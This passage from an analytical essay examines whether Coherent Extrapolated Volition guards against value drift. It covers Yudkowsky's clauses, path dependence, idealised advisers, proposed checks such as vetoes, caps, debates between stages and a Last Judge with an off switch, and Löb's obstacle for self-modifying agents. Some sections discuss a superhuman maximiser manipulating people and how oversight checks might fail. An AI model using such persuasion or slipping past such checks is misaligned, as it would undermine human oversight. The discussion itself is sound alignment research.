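The definition has eight clauses. The first four describe how the modelled people differ from the real ones, and the other four govern how the AI carries out the extrapolation and uses the result.

"Knew more" is the condition least likely to start a drift, because it mostly corrects mistakes about means, as with the boxes. It would also have helped the woman who reduced her tendency to worry and stopped visiting the old man next door, since a version of her that knew she would stop visiting him could have refused the edit.

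"Thought faster" carries more risk, because Yudkowsky uses it to cover thinking better as well, with more neurons if necessary. In his example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and after another week's thought finds a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. This change is harmless because she still wants the banana. But a week spent thinking about her values could lead her to replace several of them with one principle, as in Ngo's account of systematisation. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, the corresponding improvement is the ability to consider more arguments. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. That seems like progress, but a long talk could also lead a person to give up a value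 she ought to have kept.

The clause most likely to start a drift is "were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but the AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to be free of it one day. The AI then models a Fred with less hatred, who is horrified by the plan, so it concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

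The conclusion is surely right, but the reasoning relies on two pieces of evidence that can also be present when someone's values drift. The first is that Fred already wished to lose his hatred, but the woman also wished to reduce her loyalty to her old friends. The second is that the changed Fred looks back with horror. A paperclip maximiser would likewise look back with something like regret on every evening the woman spent with her friends, because she could have been making paperclips.

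The AI would also have to repeat the process. When a reader asked Yudkowsky about the goals people would have once they were wise enough, he answered that the AI can learn what counts as wise only from the people it is extrapolating. It should ask which definition of wisdom a person would choose if she knew more and thought faster, build a version of her that is wiser by that definition, ask that version for its own definition, and repeat, perhaps until the answers stop changing. This protects her from a stranger's idea of wisdom. But it also has the structure of the argument's second premise, because each version of her chooses the standard the AI uses to build the next.

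The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the model includes other people. Yudkowsky did not want the AI to extrapolate who someone would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. Including other people could hold back a change in one person's values, since the woman's friends could object when she stopped calling them. It could also help such a change spread from person to person.

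The next two clauses let the AI act on the result only where "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and "our wishes cohere rather than interfere". Otherwise it leaves the matter open for people to decide. For Yudkowsky, a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so this is not a simple majority vote.

The condition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" looks like the best protection against drift. Before the AI works out what Fred wants, it has to check whether Fred wants a particular desire to count towards his volition. The woman could wish to leave out any desire that came from losing an attachment. Similarly, Armstrong said he would change the path if he learned that his wish to be more altruistic ended in a plan to destroy all life.

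How much this helps depends on whether the AI consults the woman as she is now or an extrapolated version of her. The present woman cares about her friends but cannot list every way she could lose them. The extrapolated version could write a much better list, but by then she might no longer care about her friends.

The last clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", lets the whole procedure rewrite or replace itself. If the modelled people had come to see the other protections as a nuisance, they could use this clause to remove them.

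### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky also proposed three rough measures of how far the AI should trust an extrapolation. He expected to replace them with something more elegant.

Spread is the degree to which a volition is unpredictable. If the AI can say only that there is a 30% chance someone will want a banana tomorrow, that person's volition about bananas has some spread. Suppose the AI models the woman's reflection 1,000 times, with small differences in her mood and in what she reads. If she ends up devoted to tidiness in some runs, to mathematics in others and to paperclips in three, the spread is very large and the AI should do nothing on her behalf. But if all 1,000 runs end with paperclips, there is no spread, so the measure does not detect her drift.

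Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone who would not want a banana if she got one, but would complain if she didn't get one, is muddled about bananas. The academic who went round in a circle among three jobs was muddled too. A paperclip maximiser is not muddled about anything, so muddle tends to fall as the sequence goes on. This is awkward because Yudkowsky thought muddled opposition should count for less. If a woman half agrees that her loyalty is arbitrary and can't explain why she wants to keep it, her objection would carry little weight against a successor with one clear aim.

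Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it are. At short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument, but the answer would then seem obvious. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

Distance handles small steps much better than local acceptance does, because the AI measures distance from the present person and adds it up over the steps.

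It is less clear where the maximiser would fall on the scale. The woman would easily understand a wish for more paperclips. She would think it outrageous, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it incomprehensible. Medium distance is more worrying, because if the long education and argument themselves changed her terminal values, the result would seem obvious to her afterwards even if she had lost values rather than learned something.

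Yudkowsky wanted the AI to give less weight to a volition the more distant it is, with the weight falling much faster for "do this" than for "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. He thought this was a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

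Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight of a request halves every ten steps and the weight of a warning halves every 50. After 100 steps, a request would keep less than a thousandth of its original weight, and a warning would keep a quarter. A maximiser 100 steps away would therefore have almost no power to get paperclips made.

The paperclip maximiser could still issue warnings against many things, such as using steel for bridges, but Yudkowsky's rules limit that damage as well. The AI applying coherent extrapolated volition needs less agreement to prevent one narrow kind of future than to steer people into one. A ban on every use of metal except paperclips would in effect steer people into a narrow future, so it would need very wide agreement.

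These rules can discount good changes as well as bad ones, because both can lead far from the present person. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look far enough ahead to find some ordinary practice of today that people will one day regard as they now regard slavery. A volition that condemns such a practice may be as far from the present person as the maximiser is, and the rules would then give it just as little weight as a reason to do something new.

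Before he finished the paper, he also began to worry that people might never agree on a large improvement to the AI's procedure if improvements had to satisfy these rules. So he recommended including the rules about coherence and influence at the start only if they would not block large improvements. An AI built on this advice might begin without the rule that weakens distant requests.

### Asking an adviser

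CEV's main defence against drift is that the AI only models the later stages and asks them for advice, so nobody has to live as those stages would. Suppose the hundredth version of the woman has lost all taste for company. She would choose an empty house for herself, but if the AI asked what the original woman should want, she could answer, "She loves her friends, so she should see them more often." In the same way, someone who never drinks can choose a good wine for her father.

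The philosopher Peter Railton made a similar distinction in his 1986 account of what is good for a person. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his body and circumstances, and no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus may not want a drink himself, but if he imagines being in Lonnie's position, he wants Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, clear fluids are therefore what is good for Lonnie.

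CEV's wording does not specify whether its modelled people are advisers of this kind. Yudkowsky writes of "our wish" under improved conditions, and Arbital refers to what people would want the AI to do. Under either wording, a modelled person could say what she herself wants. The defence therefore needs an explicit instruction to judge on behalf of the original person.

Such an instruction works well for Lonnie-Plus, who differs from Lonnie only in what he knows and so still cares how Lonnie feels. The maximiser does not care how the woman feels. If someone asks it what she should want, its best answer is whichever one leads to the most paperclips, perhaps a career in wire manufacturing. An earlier stage could give bad advice sincerely. For example, a version of the woman who has forgotten what friendship was like might advise the original to spend less time on it and get more sleep.

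The AI could try to get round this by using the adviser's knowledge but ignoring its recommendations. A maximiser with complete knowledge would know which choices best served the woman's original values. But the AI would have to specify those values before it could ask which choices served them. If it could do that reliably, it would hardly need an adviser with new values.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel raised a doubt about idealised advisers that applies even if the adviser means well. He asked how one mind could know what every possible life would be like. For some Amish people, part of the experience of being Amish is not knowing much about other ways to live. An adviser with vivid knowledge of a hundred other lives can't experience that life as they do. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, each affects how the next one feels. The adviser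 could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but nobody has shown that a person with so many memories at once would judge well.

Sobel also suggested that the adviser might see an ordinary human life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the original person would be better off dead. A reader of the Arbital page proposed preventing this by giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the original person could have gained with enough time and resources, so that it would see her as misinformed rather than hopeless. This may well stop the adviser from pitying her, but it doesn't prevent drift, because the argument assumes that she could have become the maximiser.

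Connie Rosati questioned the adviser's authority in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). An adviser able to appreciate every kind of life would need capacities and traits that the original person lacks, and those traits would affect what appealed to the adviser. If the woman asks why this stranger's reactions should determine what is good for her, it isn't enough to reply that the stranger developed from her.

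Rosati's objection is strongest against an adviser who knows everything and much weaker against one who has learned a single fact. The advisers' authority might therefore decline gradually along a sequence, and the AI would need a way to tell how much remained. Distance could be a rough measure, but only if the AI keeps the rules that give distant advice less weight.

### The order of the arguments

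Extrapolation could also go wrong by depending on accidents. A LessWrong commenter called Marcello raised this objection in 2008, during Yudkowsky's series of posts on ethics there. A person who hears many moral arguments may come to trust some and reject others because of her mood or the order in which she heard them. Reflection is called path dependent when its result varies with the order or manner of its steps.

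A small model shows how this can happen to someone who never makes an obvious mistake. Suppose the woman divides ten points of concern equally between her friends and strangers, then hears one argument for loyalty and one for impartiality. An argument persuades her only if the group it favours already matters to her at least as much as the other, and it then moves two points to that group. If she hears the argument for loyalty first, she ends up with seven points for her friends and three for strangers, and the argument for impartiality no longer persuades her. If she hears the argument for impartiality first, the split is reversed. Both versions of her started from the same values, heard the same arguments and accepted each change they made.

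An AI cannot avoid the problem by telling her everything at once. A commenter on Armstrong's story pointed out that no human brain can hold everything there is to know, so the AI has to choose what to tell her and when. A hundred heartwarming stories might make her care more about other people, while a hundred stories of people treating each other badly might make her care less.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI should act only where the extrapolations agree. In the model, she gives both her friends and strangers at least three points whichever argument comes first. The AI could protect both and let her decide which matters more. Arbital suggests that an AI might find that nearly everyone wants to avoid death by paperclip maximiser, while people's wishes about pizza toppings vary widely. It should then prevent the deaths and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

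This rule is sensible, but nobody knows how much it would leave for the AI to do. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, argued that a prediction of what humanity will want is a range of possible futures with probabilities attached. He found it hard to imagine one volition holding across the whole range, however powerful the AI. If none did, the AI would not act, and someone else would build a less careful one. Hibbard preferred continuing interaction between people and the AI to working out a "final" volition in advance. That last criticism is only partly fair, since Yudkowsky presented CEV as a starting procedure that people could replace, and hoped that it would give humanity time to grow up.

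Another reply to Marcello is that people who learned about the effects of order would correct for them. Few people want their values to depend on which argument they heard first. If the AI showed the woman both of her possible results, she might settle on five points each. That would help, but she would have to choose a method of correction, such as taking the average or deciding that one order was more natural. The arguments for each method would also reach her in some order. Her values eventually becoming stable wouldn't prove much either, since a paperclip maximiser's values are stable too.

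A more relaxed reply is that CEV may have many acceptable results. One LessWrong commenter imagined a thousand copies of a thoughtful person living together in comfort and discussing what the AI should do, until a large majority agreed on a plan. Different runs might produce different plans, but the commenter would be content with one picked at random. CEV could have many possible answers without paperclips being as good as any of them. Yudkowsky was likewise content with the possibility of several stable end points, as long as each led to a "Nice Place to Live".

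Of the replies, this one answers Marcello best, since ordinary lives also depend on accidents and many of them go well. It does not answer the argument about drift, though, because it assumes that nearly all the end points are good. If one in 20 were a disaster, choosing among them at random would carry a 5% risk of disaster.

Another worry Armstrong raised is that if extrapolation has only a few end points, the process may determine the outcome more than the initial values do. He imagined ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand end points, so that an average of ten billion different sets of values would lead to each result. It takes about 43 yes-or-no answers to pick out a starting point but only about ten to pick out an end point, so most of what distinguished one person's values from another's would be lost.

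One reader replied that a small number of end points might mean that objective morality exists. Another said that there are often far fewer satisfactory end points than starting points. Both could be right. Children who start with different wrong ideas about long division learn to get the same answers, and we don't think this erases their individuality.

A useful test would be to change details of the process that shouldn't matter, such as the order of topics or the number of years of simulated reflection. If the end points stayed the same, that would be some evidence that they came from the people or from a moral truth. If they changed, the process would be partly determining them. Yudkowsky expected that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable ones.

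### Whether one idealisation is the right one

These difficulties would matter less if one way of improving a person were clearly correct. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that there is one. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of her would value it. The view works well for simple mistakes. For example, a man who looks after a robot without feelings, thinking it is a real puppy, would stop caring about its happiness if he knew what it was.

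Idealising a person more ambitiously produces a stranger adviser. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. It isn't conscious, as far as he can explain, and he can describe its appeal only by a weak analogy with abstract jazz. Carlsmith can create either this world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have understood something precious, or he may have become as alien as a paperclip maximiser.

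Smaller changes raise the same question. Suppose a novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it. She will think the novel opened her eyes if she reads it, and that it would have brainwashed her if she doesn't.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure for idealising a person. The first is to pick one without consulting her attitudes, such as giving her full information. This prevents mistakes about means, but people also have conflicting ends, and information alone may not determine which end should give way. The second is to use the procedure she now favours, though she may have no view about most of the choices involved. The third is to use the procedure her idealised self would favour, which is circular unless something else determines who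 that self is.

He does not conclude that reflection is useless. People can decide how much authority to give a hypothetical version of themselves, and he thinks they have to make some of these decisions without waiting for an ideal self to settle them. The woman could therefore treat advice as binding if it came from a version of her who had merely learned more medicine, and treat a version who no longer loved anyone as a curiosity.

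Carlsmith's argument also complicates the definition of value drift, which depends on what the first agent would endorse with full understanding. If she would endorse a change after some reasonable ways of giving her that understanding but not after others, there may be no definite answer to whether the change is drift. The novel may be such a case. The paperclip maximiser probably is not, since it is hard to think of a reasonable way of explaining it that would make her want to become one.

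### Agreement across people

CEV combines the volitions of everyone alive, which could provide a check that a single idealised person lacks. If one person's extrapolated self ended up wanting paperclips, billions of others would presumably object.

The check depends on how much extrapolated people would have in common. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether humans might be paperclip maximisers relative to each other. If even small deviations from human values would be disastrous in a very powerful AI, as some worry, the differences between people's values might matter in the same way. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of one perfect experience repeated for ever, or of lives lived in a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky has used as examples of a future that has lost its value. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree slightly about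 the best kind of pleasure, and then want to fill the universe with different things.

Carlsmith observes that nobody has shown that the genes, general brain design and much of the upbringing that humans share would be enough to make their values converge on reflection. He calls the assumption that they would convenient and says it still needs a defence.

Carlsmith also follows the argument further than most people would accept. Someone who reads a book or falls in love changes a little, so on this reasoning they shouldn't trust even their future self with the universe. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view himself. He thinks a great many people would use such power far better than a paperclip maximiser would, and he questions the assumptions that lead to the bleak conclusion. If every small difference in values were a disaster, the woman's first edit would already have been one, and so would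 the ordinary changes in most years of her life.

If Carlsmith's doubts about convergence are correct, an AI that acts only where people's extrapolated values agree will do little, which at least limits the harm it can do. It would be more dangerous if those values all drifted in the same direction, because they would then agree and the AI would act on them.

Agreement protects against errors that are independent of each other. Suppose 1,000 people weigh the same suitcase, each on their own bathroom scales. If each set of scales is off by about 2 kg in a random direction, the average will usually be within about 0.1 kg of the true weight. But if one factory made all the scales and they all read 2 kg too heavy, the average will also be 2 kg too heavy, and nobody will suspect it because everyone got the same reading.

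The modelled people in CEV are in some respects like the scales from one factory, and could share the same errors, because the AI improves them all by the same procedure, tells them the same facts and lets them discuss the same arguments. Kruel feared a shared error of this kind, in which people who all learned to reason with the same tools would end up with the same artificial values.

Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect the shared part to be good. Hatreds tend to cancel out because each side in a conflict hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi or Martin Luther King, add up. This is more reassuring about where an extrapolation would begin than about where it might end, because the drift in Armstrong's story begins with a wish to be more altruistic. If people's kinder wishes are the ones that add up, a drift that starts from kindness is also the one they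 are most likely to share.

A search for agreement could make this worse. Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI extrapolate further until people's wishes came together, and to try a different order of steps if they didn't, but he wanted it to test only a few possibilities and stop at the first satisfactory one. Without that limit, the AI might find agreement only once everyone had lost whatever they disagreed about. Arbital similarly warns that after a dozen attempts to define CEV, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

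A commenter on Armstrong's story proposed a different use for agreement, in which the AI could require it among different versions of the same person and count only what she would want under nearly any reasonable extrapolation. The commenter was almost certain that an end to involuntary human death would pass, and less sure about concern for simpler animals. This test would deal with much of the path dependence, because a wish that depended on hearing one argument before another would fail. Whether it would stop a drift depends on which versions the AI includes. If they have all been through a hundred improvements, they may agree because they have all lost the same values. If they include the woman as she is now, the AI will never make paperclips on her behalf, but it also won't do anything she hasn't yet learned to want.

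## Finding the wrong step, and the checks that might stop the drift

According to the fourth premise, nobody can point to the step at which a sequence went wrong. If someone could, an AI could extrapolate up to that step and stop. The woman would then keep the gains from the earlier edits and avoid the disaster at the end.

A reader of Armstrong's story, in which a wish to be more altruistic ends in a plan to destroy all life, used an imaginary conversation to show how hard it is to find the wrong step. Someone shows a young AI the seven stages as an example of how CEV should not work. The AI asks for the first forbidden transition and a general rule that prohibits it. The person isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make them a little smarter. The AI is willing, but it needs a general rule for telling which upgrades are safe.

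### Seven decisions and seven objections

Each Armstrong in the story makes one decision about what to value next. Between them, readers objected to all seven.

| Stage | Decision | A reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Become more altruistic | There is no single direction called "more altruism" |
| 2 | Become perfectly altruistic towards humans | Even if charity is easy and enjoyable, it doesn't follow that all humans matter equally |
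| 3 | Extend equal concern to all sentient creatures | Equal altruism towards all of them is impossible |
| 4 | Include all living things, since sentience has no clear definition | An unclear boundary can still matter |
| 5 | Value all worthwhile things | This amounts to valuing whatever is valuable |
| 6 | Value everything | If nothing lacks value, the word "value" is empty |
| 7 | Destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects | Life carries genetic information that took billions of years to evolve, so it would be better to confine life to one planet |

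One reader blamed the first decision, because getting the first few steps right without knowing what you were doing would be a remarkable coincidence. Another blamed the last, because the earlier ones at least had reasons. A more specific diagnosis places the mistake between the two. Altruism is concern for others, and the group of "others" keeps growing in the story without any explanation of why anyone belongs in it. If the reason is that pleasure is good and pain is bad, humans and the higher animals belong but viruses and rocks don't, so the series should end with the third Armstrong.

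Another reader thought the first Armstrong had no right to reject the result merely because he disliked it, since his own values might have implications he hadn't noticed and would find even more absurd. This reader still felt virtually certain that something had gone wrong in the story, but because of the poor reasoning at each stage rather than the ending.

Armstrong did not think the seventh stage deserved any credit for having grown out of his own values. He wrote that he could probably come to accept any values under torture, and nobody would think that gave those values authority over him. An obvious objection is that he would have chosen each step in the story, but not the torture. He answered that a person may trust the self he wants to be to do the right things without trusting that self to want to become the right person in turn, especially several stages later.

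The objections count against the fourth premise in this story, since several of them identify real mistakes. But the readers knew how the story ended, so they knew to look for a mistake, and a person at the third stage has no such warning. It is also hard to turn the objections into rules. Forbidding any change that someone can't fully specify would stop the first Armstrong, but it would also stop almost anyone who resolves to be a better person.

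### A bad end without a bad first step

A smoother sequence would give readers less to object to. Suppose the woman's concern for other people starts at 100 points and each edit removes one. This creates a version of the paradox of the heap, or sorites paradox: her values are acceptable at 100 points. If they are acceptable at some number of points, they are also acceptable at one fewer, because the difference is so small. Therefore they are acceptable at zero.

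The conclusion is false, but perhaps no single edit is to blame, because acceptability may come in degrees. If it falls steadily from 1 at 100 points to 0 at no points, every edit lowers it by the same hundredth. Each "if" statement in the argument is then very nearly true, and a hundred small errors add up to a large one. Some philosophers reject degrees and hold that her values stop being acceptable at an exact point, although nobody can discover where it is. The fourth premise holds on either view, because it requires only that no step be *identifiably* the wrong one.

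The fourth and fifth Armstrongs make the opposite mistake. They notice that sentience and life have no sharp boundaries, and conclude that whatever lies on either side deserves the same concern. A reader identified this as the fallacy of grey, which treats all shades of grey as equal because nothing is purely black or white. Anyone who rejects that reasoning about viruses should also reject it about the story, where the lack of a sharp line between good and bad stages doesn't make the last stage as good as the first.

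The drift can still be stopped. Nobody suddenly becomes competent to vote on their 18th birthday, but a minimum age of 18 still keeps six-year-olds from voting. The woman could likewise set a rule that her concern for others must never fall below 80 points. The young AI in the imaginary conversation would then have its answer, which is that the first forbidden edit is the 21st and the rule is a limit on the total. The 21st edit is no worse than the 20th, just as a commitment point may be special only because someone chose it.

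This works because the example supplies a scale on which every edit is a loss. In a real sequence, the person would have to decide which changes to count. If she counted every change in her values, the limit would stop her from becoming kinder as well as crueller.

### Four sequences to test the checks on

A check on drift should stop bad sequences of changes without stopping good ones. It should allow a six-year-old who cares mostly about play to become an adult who cares about work and her own children. It should also allow a racist to gradually accept that people of every race should have equal rights. But it should stop the hundred pills of Murder-Gandhi and the woman's path to becoming a paperclip maximiser.

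| Check | Child | Racist | Murder-Gandhi | Paperclip path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting person may veto the end point | Often blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| No more than three steps | Cuts short | Cuts short | Stops at three pills | Cuts short |
| The last stage must convince the first by fair argument | Allows in part | Sometimes allows | Blocks | Blocks, if nobody can manipulate |
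| Separate runs must agree | Allows | Allows if most runs get there | Allows | Blocks only an accidental path |
| The latest stage must approve | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| A Last Judge may refuse the outcome | Allows | Depends on the judge | Blocks | Blocks |

### Vetoes and caps

One of Armstrong's readers proposed that the AI should treat each change in its picture of a person's values as an action that needs her consent. The AI would predict all the changes that would follow, and if she would find them unpalatable, it would not make the first. This would prevent the woman's drift towards paperclips from starting.

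The same reader saw what was wrong with it. A profound racist would never accept a version of his values that wasn't racist, even if it came from better information and fewer biases. Another reader imagined a white man in the 18th century who refused to give black people rights because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. He correctly predicts where the argument leads, so he rejects even the first improvement. The same kind of foresight protected Gandhi in the example with 100 pills.

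The child might also refuse to grow up. One reader pictured children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and set out to solve "the problem of growing up". Another doubted that the children's terminal values would change much, since many adults put up with work and bills only to live as pleasantly as they did as children. Armstrong replied that his institute had considered whether it would be right, or even obligatory, to allow "superbabies" with the intelligence of adults and the preferences of children. So it isn't obvious that a child who refused would be making a mistake.

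A veto is also a poor way to choose a stopping point. By his original values, Gandhi does best with 33 pills, but he would still prefer 66 pills to none, because $66 million is slightly more than the $65.3 million of harm. If he can only accept or refuse the outcome he is offered, whoever makes the offer can take him to 66 pills and leave him only $660,000 better off.

The reader who described the veto suggested a compromise of allowing at most two or three steps between a person and her extrapolated self. That limit would prevent anything horrifying but still allow some growth. For example, the racist might come to accept a black neighbour, though not a black mayor.

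The cap depends on how people count steps. Someone could get round it by combining 30 edits and calling them one. In the toy model at the start of this report, a single small step towards valuing paperclips changed the agent's behaviour almost completely, so three steps could already be too many. The proposal also allowed the extrapolated person to raise the limit later. Under a cap of three, Gandhi would take three pills, and the man with 97% of his reluctance could then approve three more. If this continued, he would have taken all 100 after 34 rounds. The cap holds if only the original Gandhi may raise it, but it is then another veto.

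### Letting the stages argue

Vetoes and caps depend on how far a person's values have moved, regardless of the reason. Another of Armstrong's readers proposed looking at the reasons. The AI would simulate an argument between the person at the first stage and the same person at the seventh. If the first-stage person were convinced, the seventh-stage values would count as hers, regardless of what the real person thought beforehand. If she could follow the argument only as far as the fourth stage, the AI would stop there.

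This is the most promising of the checks because it is meant to separate growth from drift, not just large changes from small ones. The racist might discover that his beliefs about other people were false, but no fact a paperclip maximiser could offer the woman would make her want paperclips for their own sake.

But a maximiser with superhuman intelligence might not need good reasons to persuade someone. A second reader asked how the AI would tell honest persuasion from hypnosis, brainwashing or manipulation. The seventh stage might not think hypnosis is wrong. Its society might consider hypnosis the most efficient way to communicate with lesser beings, and a long honest discussion a waste of resources that could have saved lives.

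The first reader then tightened the rules so that neither side could argue in a way the other would consider unfair if they knew all the facts, and the system would correct both sides' factual errors. A third reader objected that "all the facts" would have to mean the morally relevant ones, and deciding which facts are relevant is much of what CEV is supposed to work out. An AI that already knew whether each feature of an action counted for or against it, and how much, wouldn't need CEV.

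The next proposal was to let the two sides exchange only text, in the form of if-then statements with probabilities. This would make hypnosis harder, though the proposer wasn't sure it would become impossible. It would also exclude much of what honestly changes people's minds. A year spent working beside someone he expected to despise may change a bigot more than what he reads. The proposer wondered how many racists would give up their racism this way, and suggested that we might just have to accept that some would not.

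### Other runs and later stages

Separate extrapolations can check each other, because a result that appears in only a few runs is probably partly due to chance, as the discussion of path dependence showed. This check works fairly well for the child, because most upbringings lead her to care about more than play, while her choice of career can stay open. It wouldn't catch Gandhi's drift, since he gets the same hundred offers in every run and accepts them for the same reasons. The racist could have the reverse problem if every run began in the same segregated town and used the same library.

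Approval by the latest stage is the weakest check. One reader argued that the extrapolation should continue as long as the later versions of a person are more competent, moral and responsible. But we can't easily tell whether they are more moral. After 100 pills, Murder-Gandhi is content, as the maximiser is, because he has $100 million and no objection to murder.

The later stages can still give useful warnings. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to search for outcomes that people would predictably regret, and to change the rules before they happened. This would catch an edit that left someone miserable and aware of what she had lost, but it would miss any loss that the person didn't regret.

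Another reader proposed changing the process of reflection. In CEV as this reader understood it, a person's ordinary desires change to fit her wishes about what to desire. If Armstrong wishes to be more altruistic, his special love for his family has to weaken. In a *reflective equilibrium*, adjustments go in both directions, so his love for his family could also lead him to wish for less altruism. He would probably end up closer to where he began. But a slaveholder who believes that all men are equal, and feels contempt for his slaves, could also reach equilibrium by weakening the principle to fit his contempt.

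### The Last Judge

In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky considered a check by someone outside the sequence. Before irrevocably starting the AI, its programmers might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome and either approve or reject it. The judge could not ask for changes.

He explained that restriction by writing, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Programmers who kept rejecting outcomes until they saw one they liked would be choosing the future for everyone else. He would allow them perhaps three attempts. Choosing among three possibilities takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, so their influence would be small. Choosing among sixteen would take four bits, and he thought anyone who needed that many attempts should rethink the whole strategy.

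Yudkowsky also asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. The abolitionists might have been glad that slavery was gone, but most of them would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. He expected that something about the distant future would horrify people today, however well things went.

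The judge does well in the table partly because the good sequences there end at values a judge today would already share. A judge from 1800 might have refused the racist's change of heart. When an outcome goes beyond the judge's moral understanding, the Last Judge is in much the same position as the starting person who holds a veto, though a tolerant judge may refuse less often.

Tolerance has a drawback too, since it can let more disasters through. Suppose that 20 of every 100 possible outcomes are disasters (these numbers are invented). A strict judge recognises 19 of them but also refuses 24 of the 80 good outcomes because they look horrifying. He accepts 57 outcomes, including one disaster, so the risk is about 1.8%. A more tolerant judge refuses only four good outcomes but misses four disasters. He accepts 80 outcomes, including those four disasters, so the risk is 5%.

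Some outcomes would be hard for anyone to judge, much harder than a solar system full of paperclips. Yudkowsky discussed an AI that gave every individual their own extrapolated wish. Infants have no wish to grow into ordinary adults, so the AI might turn them into something else. The judge would see grieving parents and wise-sounding philosophical justifications, and would have to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky thought he would get at least one of ten such questions wrong.

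He left open whether a Last Judge would be necessary, and warned that one would be difficult to set up safely. His general rule was to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. The AI would have to be significantly better than its programmers at checking its own plans before anyone relied on it to do so.

### Why proofs do not settle it

These checks might seem unnecessary if each stage could be certain that the next had the same values, but near-certainty is not enough for a long series. If the woman is 99.9% sure that each edit preserves her terminal values, and the risks are independent, the chance that 1,000 edits all do so is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 99% sure of the whole series, she would need the risk from each edit to be no more than about one in 100,000. Ordinary judgement is unlikely to be that reliable, so researchers have looked to mathematical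 proof.

The simplest plan is to accept a modification only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a comment in a discussion of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this as the obvious strategy and the starting point of the institute's research. According to the comment, the difficulty arises when an agent has to trust a successor that will use the same plan. The plan would also rule out safe modifications that have no proof, but the agent could do without those.

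In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve others, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, obstructs the most straightforward design for such agents.

Let T be a formal theory, a set of axioms and rules of proof that covers at least basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem concerns any statement P that T can express:

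If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

It sounds harmless to assume that whatever T proves is true. By the theorem, though, T can prove this about a particular statement only if it can already prove the statement itself. The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability:

1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then P".
2. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves that it proves S, and the two together give a proof of P. So if T proves S, T proves P, and this reasoning can itself be carried out within T.
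3. We assumed that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combining this with step 2, T proves "if T proves S, then P".
4. That statement is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. T therefore proves that it proves S, and by step 3 it proves P.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because a successor that predictable would be of little use. It therefore needs a general proof in T that whenever the successor proves an action safe in T, the action really is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions it already proves safe. If T proved it for every possible action, T would also prove every possible action safe, including the disastrous ones.

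LessWrong's wiki entry *tiling agents* calls this inability to establish trust the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle doesn't imply that the successor is dangerous. Even if the successor shared the first agent's goals exactly and never made a mistake, the first agent still couldn't approve it by this method.

One way out is to give the successor a weaker theory. A theory can often prove that everything a weaker one proves is true, so an agent that reasons with T₁₀₀ could trust a successor that reasons with T₉₉, which could trust one that reasons with T₉₈. But each generation can then prove less than the last, even though it is meant to be an improvement, and after 100 generations no weaker theory is left in the series. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

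One reader of the seven Armstrongs joked that Yudkowsky's CEV had run into Yudkowsky's Löb problem. In both cases, a mind has to approve a more capable one whose conclusions it can't check individually. Armstrong said he had thought of his objection well before he heard of Löb's theorem. The resemblance is only partial, because the Löb problem arises even when every successor has the same goals, whereas the trouble in Armstrong's story is that the goals change.

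### Trust without proof

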